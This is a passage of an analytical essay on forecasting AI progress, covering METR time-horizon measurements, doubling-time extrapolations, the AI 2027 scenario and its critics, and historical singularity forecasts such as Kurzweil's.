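The loops that pass through factories also take much longer than the software loop. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research institute Forethought, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates rest on qualitative reasoning, so their order is more reliable than the exact numbers. Chip production, the loop ranked most likely to keep accelerating, also has the longest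 cycle, because a new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip. Robots might eventually build factories faster, but the first of those robots would have to be made in factories that people built at the old speed.

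## Extrapolating today's measures of AI capability

Estimates of the returns to AI research help predict what would happen once AI systems take over that research, but not when they will take it over. Forecasters usually estimate that date by extending a trend in what AI systems can already do. The most influential such trend is in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work.

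### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

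Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers rated most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times. AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate.

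A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a system with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for two hours. On a few programming problems from METR's own work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Systems did worse on the messier ones, although they improved about as fast on those as on the rest.

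A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon isn't always the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but they see no reason why this pattern must continue for longer tasks. The horizon could jump with little real improvement if difficulty levels off again, or stall while the systems kept getting better if difficulty rises steeply.

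### Where the measure stands

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure with 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated", because the best systems could already do most of the tasks.

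METR posts new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at recent rates. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

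METR estimated that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours. The latest point on the best-known chart in AI forecasting is therefore a lower bound that depends on a handful of tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the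 systems to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

### How the choice of data moves the date

METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks. The older set gave 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024.

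The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It extends the trend to a working month (167 hours, about 3.4 doublings away) and a working year (2,000 hours, about 7 doublings away). The four-month row uses a round figure that several forecasters adopted in 2026.

| Doubling time | Data | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year | Months to a working year |
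|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 | 20 |
| 4 months | Recent estimates | May 2027 | August 2028 | 28 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | October 2028 | 30 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | January 2028 | January 2030 | 45 |

The starting value matters less than the choice of period. With a four-month doubling time, the trend reaches a working year about seven months earlier if it starts from 55 hours instead of 16, and less than four months later if it starts from 8.5.

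Kwa and colleagues' 2025 forecast depended on which models they included. With all their data, their central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was mid-2029. With only models from 2024 and 2025, they estimated a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. They had low confidence in the faster trend because it came from seven models. They also warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work, which the calculation did not cover. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends trends from 2019 and 2023 to a horizon of one working year and includes a similar warning. It leaves every model with a horizon above 16 hours out of its fits. This avoids unreliable values, but it may also make the trend look slower than it is, because it removes only high values.

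Choosing a period sensibly requires a view about why progress sped up in 2024. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, links the fast pace to companies using a rapidly growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep multiplying. This is the kind of conditional forecast Popper wanted, because it identifies something that could end the trend.

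### Shrinking doublings and the AI 2027 model

All these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The doubling times are then 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and n doublings take 40(1 − 0.9^n) months. As in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, so the formula reaches infinity after 40 months from any starting value.

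| Starting horizon | Months to 2,000 hours, constant doublings | Months to 2,000 hours, shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 44 | 27 |
| 1 minute | 67 | 33 |
| 1 second | 91 | 36 |
| 1 millisecond | 131 | 39 |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, a system that could do only a millisecond of human work would be just a year and a half behind one that could do 16 hours. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on that assumption rather than on the measurements.

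This assumption had a large role in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. That year was a likely date for this rather than a median estimate, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. Co-author Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built supporting forecasts, one of which extrapolated METR's time horizon. They gave a probability of roughly 40 to 45 per cent that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

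In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models. He pointed out that the formula reaches infinity within a few years, and that even extremely small starting horizons barely delay this. He thought the modelers had given little justification for the shrinking, and that the curve matched past horizons badly. A graph they had circulated also turned out to show a curve that the model didn't produce.

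Later data allow a rough check of the match. The curves in the table run from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to 16 hours in April 2026, and the table compares them with METR's measurements at two dates in between.

| Each doubling shrinks by | GPT-4, March 2023 | o3, April 2025 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 minutes | 3.9 hours | Never |
| 5% | 4.5 minutes | 2.3 hours | July 2032 |
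| 10% | 1.7 minutes | 1.0 hour | March 2028 |
| Measured | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 hours | – |

A doubling time that shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling shrinks too fast to fit the data, as titotal argued, but a constant doubling time also fits badly. METR still prefers an exponential to a hyperbola, but bases this on models released up to March 2025. A curve with 5 per cent shrinking comes closest, and it reaches infinity in 2032. But two exponentials, with a doubling time of 7.3 months before GPT-4 and 4.5 months after it, fit nearly as well and never reach infinity. There are only four data points, one of them a lower bound, and they come from two sets of tasks, so they aren't enough to distinguish a steady acceleration from a single change of pace.

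Lifland replied that titotal had found real mistakes, including the graph, and corrected several of them. He still defended the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The authors expected that a system able to do month-long projects would need few new skills to do two-month ones. They also argued that if AI will one day match people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite on that day, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

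The argument about matching people is weaker than it looks, because people also fail at long projects. A system exactly as good as people could therefore have a finite horizon. When METR scored its human testers in the same way as AI systems, their horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early on hard tasks.

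In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasts with a model in which the horizon depends on computing power and research effort rather than the date. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later. In April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier, after new measurements led it to estimate a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

The dispute over whether the doubling time is shrinking matters less for planning over the next few years than its prominence suggests. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, it reaches a working year after 28 months with a constant doubling time, 24 months if each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, and 21 months if each takes 10 per cent less. The horizon never becomes infinite with a constant doubling time, but does so after 80 months with 5 per cent shrinking and 40 months with 10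 per cent.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

An infinite time horizon makes sense, unlike an infinite population. Suppose a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a task would take a human. If that chance is 10 per cent, the system has even odds of finishing a 6.6-hour task; at 1 per cent, a 69-hour task; and at 0.1 per cent, a 693-hour task. If it never makes a fatal mistake, its time horizon is infinite.

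Ord treats an infinite horizon as close to his example of a coordinate singularity, in which a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task. The system might still be poor at learning from experience, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity. Another system could be much more capable at the same kind of work by solving harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would make AI development infinitely fast, because the horizon measures how long a task can be, not how quickly the system does it.

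The infinity in the AI 2027 formula is possible in principle, but it would be a much smaller event than it sounds. It also couldn't be observed directly, since nobody can time people on tasks of unlimited length.

### Hyperbolas and a straight line

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Cam Pedersen, February 2026) fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. The essay is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but its method is more careful than some serious attempts. For each measure, Pedersen tried many possible dates for the curve to reach infinity and checked which gave the best fit. If the data are heading to infinity at a particular date, the fit is best there and gets worse for later dates. Otherwise, the fit keeps improving as the date gets later, and the answer depends only on where the search stopped.

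Only one of the five measures, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, curved towards infinity at a particular date, a Tuesday in 2034. It measures what researchers choose to write about, and Pedersen says it won't become infinite. The other four gave no date: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; and the share of code written with the assistant Copilot.

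He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people get excited about them faster and faster. He may be right about the excitement, but his data don't support a constant rate of improvement. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, and he had only two data points for Copilot.

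A better candidate for a straight line is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together. As Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch doesn't tie the scores to an outside unit such as human time. This lets it include many more kinds of test, but makes a score harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from first to last is about 14 points a year, and a straight line between those two scores would put GPT-5 at 152. The index rose more slowly before 2024.

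The index and the time horizon largely describe the same progress on different scales. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. A forecaster can therefore describe recent progress as linear, using the index, or exponential, using the horizon, and neither trend reaches infinity at a finite date.

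Anthropic's version of the index does show acceleration. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

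Several things could explain why the industry-wide trend hasn't accelerated in the same way. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional.

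Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Progress on all these measures has depended on rapidly growing inputs. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about four- or fivefold a year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI examined the supply of electricity, chips and data and concluded that this growth could probably continue until 2030, when a training run could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did.

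Money may run short before physical resources do. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly in data centres, 77 per cent more than in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass a tenth of current US economic output in 2029 and the whole of it in 2033. Investors might finance spending of a tenth of US output if AI earned enough, but they could not finance spending equal to all of it.

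Electricity supply would limit the trend a little later. The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre at just under one gigawatt in September 2026. Nine more doublings would bring a single site to about 480 gigawatts by 2035, equal to the average electricity use of the United States. Companies can spread training over several sites, but this does not reduce the total power needed.

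These limits affect the slower forecasts more than the faster ones. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a working year in August 2028, before spending became clearly unsustainable. With a 196-day doubling time, it would take until January 2030, and growth in the inputs would probably have slowed by then. Better algorithms could make up for some of that slowdown. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

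### How recent forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI performance on tasks that a computer can score have mostly been too low. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models' time horizon doubled every 207 days, or every 143 days for models from 2024. From o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the slower trend gives about six hours for April 2026, and the faster one gives about ten. METR measured at least 16 hours, although its wide confidence interval includes 10.

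Even specialists with recent data have underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits forecasts that its author, a METR researcher, made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Only a month after making the forecasts, the researcher thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

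The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found larger errors. In its 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but the participants also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on a newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

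AI 2027 at first erred in the other direction. The AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had the leading company working on algorithms only 50 per cent faster in early 2026, so a doubling by October looks early. But the two figures measure different things, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

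Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside AI companies. At Google, AI systems reached 80 per cent success only on research tasks that take a human up to about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times longer, and he calculates that those in AI 2027 were more than 100 times longer.

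Part of that gap comes from how METR times people. If its contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as someone who knows the code, correcting for this shrinks a 33-fold difference to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The messiness of real work may well explain the rest, which would agree with METR's November results on judgement.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts required. If both horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 20 months. If the internal horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves, so success on real work could stay flat while the system gets better. A company could check this by testing each new model on the same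 set of real tasks and having its own experts grade the results.

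## What a fair critique has to show

Naam and Mowshowitz drew nearly opposite conclusions about AI progress in 2026, but both relied on figures that readers can check against later measurements. Most arguments about open-ended extrapolation are vaguer. A critic points out that no exponential lasts forever and a forecaster answers that this one has lasted so far, but neither point helps a reader judge what to expect by 2035.

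### Tests for a critique

It is easy to show that growth must end some day. A critic who wants to show that a particular forecast is wrong has more to do:

- Answer a claim that somebody holds. Refuting a literal infinity leaves a forecast of thousandfold growth untouched. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts Kurzweil's dates, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil doesn't extend his curves indefinitely.
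- Name the premise that fails. The historical trend and AI that improves AI are separate arguments for a singularity, and a critic can defeat one without touching the other.
- Give the limit in the units of the measure, and say when the trend will reach it. One contributor to a set of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* says that "a simple resistive term" removes any singularity. That is true, but the term could stop growth at twice today's level or at a trillion times that level.
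- Give a cause for the slowdown. Otherwise a few slow years could be noise, or a pause between one technology and the next.
- Hold the rival curve to the same standard. A logistic curve is a forecast too, and Modis's fitted ceilings failed badly.
- Choose comparison cases by a rule fixed in advance, because anyone who goes looking for stalled technologies will find some.
- State a dated result that would prove the critique wrong. Otherwise the critic can postpone the slowdown every year, just as some forecasters postpone the singularity.

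Adam Becker, a science writer, does better than most on these tests in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across and the smallest transistors ever made are about 0.3, so he concludes that transistors will never get appreciably smaller. He gives a measurable limit and a physical reason for it. But the 0.3-nanometre figure is a laboratory record, and the transistors in commercial chips are still tens of nanometres across. The limit also applies to size, while Kurzweil measures calculations per second per dollar.

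Becker argues that no successor to silicon now in sight could keep Kurzweil's trend going much past 2030. This claim can be tested, because he will have been wrong if computing is still getting cheaper at its old rate in the mid-2030s.

### What the forecaster owes

Forecasters, in turn, should state how far ahead they are predicting, because errors grow with time, and give an error range that allows for the chance that they chose the wrong curve. They should also list the conditions the trend depends on, so that others can watch for changes, and say where the model stops applying.

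Forecasters often don't say where their model stops applying, perhaps because that sounds like admitting failure. Ord thinks such limits are acceptable: "It's OK for a model to only have a finite domain of applicability." Biologists routinely use models with such limits. A gut bacterium in a rich broth can divide every 20 minutes. If this exponential growth continued for 44 hours, the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth. In a one-litre flask, the exponential formula fails after about 13 hours, when there are roughly a trillion cells and the food is running out. Biologists don't reject the formula for being wrong about the second day, because it works until then, over twelve orders of magnitude.

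Ord thinks a model should fit some stretch of growth well, predict it better than equally simple alternatives, and explain why the growth is so fast. On his account of generation times, a hyperbola could fit AI progress only while automation is still shortening each round of improvement, so a forecaster who uses a hyperbola should estimate how short a round can get.

Vinge met some of these duties. His 1993 forecast gave a window of 2005 to 2030, and in 2005 he described what the forecast's failure would look like. His notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) list failed large software projects, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) adds growing software bloat with shrinking payoff. These are sensible signs to watch, but he set no thresholds. Large software projects have failed in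 every decade since they began, so a defender and a critic could both cite the same year as evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Many critics would say that forecasters carry the whole burden of proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Thorstad applies much the same standard to an intelligence explosion. Probability theory supports the maxim. When the odds against a claim are a thousand to one, just making them even requires evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

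It is hard to decide which claims are extraordinary. Chalmers told Becker that claims of exponential growth "aren't especially extraordinary" in technology, where they are quite common. Becker describes how his own sense of what was plausible misled him. In early 2020, when the United States had a handful of known COVID-19 cases, he read a prediction that it would have hundreds of thousands by the end of March. He could find nothing wrong with the prediction but thought it too unlikely to be true. The country had about 190,000 confirmed cases on 31 March.

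One good prediction doesn't prove much, though. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Ebola could infect up to 1.4 million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if conditions didn't change. They did change, and the whole epidemic ended with about 29,000 reported cases. In both epidemics the early growth was real, and the useful question was what might interrupt it and when.

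The usual reply to the maxim is that "the trend stops soon" is also a forecast, because it gives at least a rough date and can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a trend has held for seven years, about as long as METR's series, and we know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule for repeated successes, with each year as one trial, gives an 80 per cent chance that the trend lasts at least two more years, a 50 per cent chance that it lasts at least eight more, and a 29 per cent chance that it lasts at least 20 more.

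The burden of proof depends on the forecast horizon. Someone who expects a trend to break within two years needs a reason, and so does someone who expects 20 more years of growth. This seems fairer than placing the whole burden on one side, and it fits the evidence from hindcasts, where a forecast based only on the trend could sensibly extend no further ahead than the length of the record.

The calculation covers only whether a trend in some measure will continue. To argue from that trend to minds far beyond ours, the singularity's defenders still need premises about what the measure captures and what such minds could do, and each premise needs its own evidence.

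### The analogy with transport

The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave a well-known version of the transport analogy in a 2007 talk, *Shaping the future*. For most of history nobody travelled faster than a galloping horse. Top speed then followed an S-curve, rising fastest between 1920 and 1950 and flattening after 1970. People in 1950 expected transport to keep getting faster, but the big improvements came in computing. Stross thought computing in 2007 was where transport had been in the 1930s and would also level off.

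In *The Perils of Extrapolation*, Peter Frase (2011) used this argument against two American bloggers, Kevin Drum and Matt Yglesias, who had been impressed by a book about automation. According to Frase, both assumed that Moore's law would continue indefinitely. Drum predicted that AI would go from 10 per cent of a human brain to 100 per cent so fast that it would seem to come from nowhere.

The analogy does show that a steep trend that has lasted more than a century can flatten within a few years, while informed people still expect it to continue. Anyone who argues that computing must keep improving because it always has needs to explain why the same reasoning failed when Stine applied it to speed.

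The objection to extrapolating trends indefinitely has much less force against Drum. Going from 10 per cent to 100 per cent takes 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years if computing power doubles every two years. The trend also had to last until machines reached 10 per cent, but it didn't have to continue indefinitely. Frase would have had to show that it would end before machines reached 100 per cent.

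Frase also treats the two curves differently. He says someone on the early part of the curve can't tell an exponential from an S-curve, but he is inclined to think microprocessors are on the S-curve. His two reasons, taken from Stross, are that new technologies usually level off and that a chip can't have more components than atoms. The largest chips had about 3 billion transistors when he wrote and 80 billion by 2022, an increase of nearly five doublings. This doesn't refute him, because he gave no date for the leveling off. If he had predicted that no chip would have more than 20 billion transistors in 2022, he would have been wrong, but his readers would have known what he was claiming.

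The analogy also gives no reason to expect computing to slow down. Travel speeds levelled off for reasons that engineers understand. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which makes faster airliners expensive to run. To reach twice the speed with the same engines, a rocket must square the ratio of its fuelled weight to its empty weight, so a ratio of 8 becomes 64. Becker similarly says that going appreciably faster would take resources that only large nations, and perhaps multinational corporations, could muster. None of this applies to computing, and Sandberg (2018) notes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that processing speed is still far from its physical limits.

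The argument that atoms set a limit doesn't depend on the comparison with aeroplanes. Stross doesn't say when chips will reach that limit, but his figures for data storage are enough to work out a date for storage. The densest medium he can imagine is a diamond that stores data in the order of its carbon atoms, at about 2.4 × 10²² bits per gram. In 2007 ten euros bought a one-gigabyte memory card, and he expected the same money to buy a hundred times as much storage every decade. A card of that kind weighs about two grams, so the trend had room for a further six-trillionfold improvement and could have continued until about 2070.

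The growth in storage per euro slowed much sooner than Stross forecast. By 2024, ten euros bought somewhat over 100 gigabytes, while his trend implied about 2,500. He was right to expect a slowdown, but he didn't forecast one this early because the only limit he had calculated was decades away.

The choice of measure matters too. According to *Speed is not the only measure of progress*, Alex Harrowell objected to a later version of the argument, saying that civil aviation became economically and socially interesting only after speeds stopped rising. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, at roughly the same speed. Stross himself notes that Americans travel nearly fifty times as far each year as they did in 1900. If AI followed the same path, its largest effects could come after its capability leveled off.

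A critic would have to replace the single analogy with a list of technologies chosen by a rule to show that AI will level off below some stated capability. The rule might be to include every technology whose performance had risen at least a hundredfold by 1960. The critic would then have to count how many stalled in the next 20 years, find what the stalled ones had in common, and show that AI shares those features. Stross and Frase didn't try to do this, and a blog post or a talk may not be the place for it, but without this evidence the analogy shows only that a plateau is possible.

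### A century of change in eight hours

The historian Michael Bess objects to Kurzweil's figures. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the progress of the whole 20th century was equal to about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected the world to make as much progress again in 14 years, by 2014, and then again in seven. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of Bess's books, Bess keeps halving the time. The fifteenth period lasts about eight hours, and he finds it absurd that a century of change could happen so quickly.

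Bess presents this as what happens when someone extends an exponential. But his halving times, like those in Solomonoff's model, have a finite total, here 28 years, so his series reaches infinity in 2028. No exponential does that. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, put the doubling time for the rate of progress at about ten years, and a summary of a talk by Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, gives the same figure. After t years the rate is then 2^(t/10) times the rate in 2000, and the total progress, in years at that old rate, is

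14.4 × (2^(t/10) − 1)

The table shows how long each successive 20 years' worth of progress takes.

| 20th century's worth of progress | Bess's halving | Rate doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 years | 12.5 years |
| Second | 7 years | 6.6 years |
| Third | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Fifth | 10.5 months | 2.8 years |
| Tenth | 10 days | 1.4 years |
| Fifteenth | 7.5 hours | 11 months |

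The two columns start close together, which is why Kurzweil's rounded figures of 14 and 7 look like the beginning of a halving series. By the fifteenth period they differ by a factor of about 1,100. Kurzweil also believed that the acceleration was accelerating, so his times would shrink somewhat faster than those in the last column. Still, he wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite.

Kurzweil wouldn't have found the eight hours absurd anyway. In the same essay he imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's, work a million times faster, and make a century of progress in an hour. He means a century at the 2001 rate, so this is nearly 40 times as fast as Bess's final period. A reductio works only if the opponent rejects the conclusion or something we know rules it out. Bess has shown that Kurzweil's figures lead to a very strange result if they keep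 halving, but Kurzweil says openly that he expects one.

Bess could have argued that some kinds of progress take a minimum amount of time. Much of the 20th century's progress consisted of building things like power grids, roads and factories. If another century's worth of progress must include at least one round of factory building, and that takes two years, then the period containing that progress can't be any shorter. With the rate of progress doubling every ten years, the periods shrink to two years in about 2034. Kurzweil could answer that later progress will happen mostly in software, but then he would no longer be comparing it with a century of building roads and power grids.

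Bess's own comparison, a nuclear chain reaction, also partly weakens his case. He says that fission doubles for many hundreds of cycles before the material runs out or blows apart, but about 81 doublings would use up a kilogram of uranium, and 200 would take more atoms than the Earth contains. This is a good example of how to locate a limit, because a physicist can calculate it in advance and explain what causes it. But a chain reaction that ends after 80 doublings can still destroy a city, and people who fear an intelligence explosion don't have to assume that it would last any longer.

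A better reductio extends the curve into the past. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, from about 2002, does this with Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress. The claim implies growth of about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every ten years. With a constant doubling time, each decade brings as much progress as all previous history. The ten years to 2002 would then have matched all earlier progress since a million years BC, including farming, writing and modern medicine. *How Much Progress?* concludes that this can't be right under any reasonable definition of progress.

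Unlike Bess, the post compares Kurzweil's figures with a past that everyone knows. Its weakness is that Kurzweil thought the doubling time was longer in earlier periods, so he could reject a constant rate applied over a million years.

The first two periods in Kurzweil's forecast are a stronger argument against him than the fifteenth. By his figures, the world should have changed as much between 2000 and 2014 as it did in the whole 20th century, and as much again by 2021. American output per hour rose roughly ninefold in the 20th century and by about a third between 2000 and 2014. Kurzweil would object that productivity is the wrong measure, but he never gave a unit for progress in general, and it is hard to think of one by which those 14 years match the century that brought antibiotics, aeroplanes and computers.

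### Kurzweil's dates for cheap computing

Kurzweil's forecasts were much better when he used a measurable unit. In his 2001 essay, he predicted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He used the same estimate of the brain's capacity as in his 1999 book and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected the same sum to buy the capacity of all human brains combined by about 2049, and one cent to be enough by about 2059. These predictions have clear dates and thresholds, and the first date has passed.

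In 2023, $1,000 in 2001 dollars could buy one of the best consumer graphics cards, but that card was 30 to 240 times too slow to meet Kurzweil's forecast, depending on how precise the arithmetic has to be. He expected supercomputers to reach the same speed by 2010, and they did so only about two years late.

Kurzweil gave no error range for his dates. He argued that even if his estimate of the brain's capacity was wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would shift by only a few years, since computing would improve by a factor of 100 in about six years. That is correct only if computing improves as fast as he predicted, and a slower trend was the largest risk to the forecast. His formula has the doubling time shrinking from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. Graphics processors actually took about two and a half years to double, and at that pace a factor of 100 takes 17 years. The shortfall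 of 2023 would then last until some time between 2035 and 2043.

He was more careful to state the conditions his forecast depended on. He said that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would then need a new basis, probably three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes or something similar. He also assumed that spending on computing would keep growing exponentially. Because he wrote these conditions down, we can check which of them held. Spending did grow, but silicon lasted past his date, and none of the successors he listed has replaced it. He didn't say how far a late successor would push back his dates.

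Kurzweil also said his model would hold until computing approached the physical limits of matter and energy, which he expected within a couple of centuries but not in this century. His own formula contradicts that timing. For 2100, it gives about 2 × 10⁵⁸ calculations per second for $1,000. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, even if all its mass turns into energy. Under the formula, a $1,000 computer would pass the limit for one kilogram in about 2090, and by 2100 it would have to weigh at least 40,000 tonnes. The formula must therefore fail before the end of the century, which Kurzweil could have found by calculating its value for 2100.
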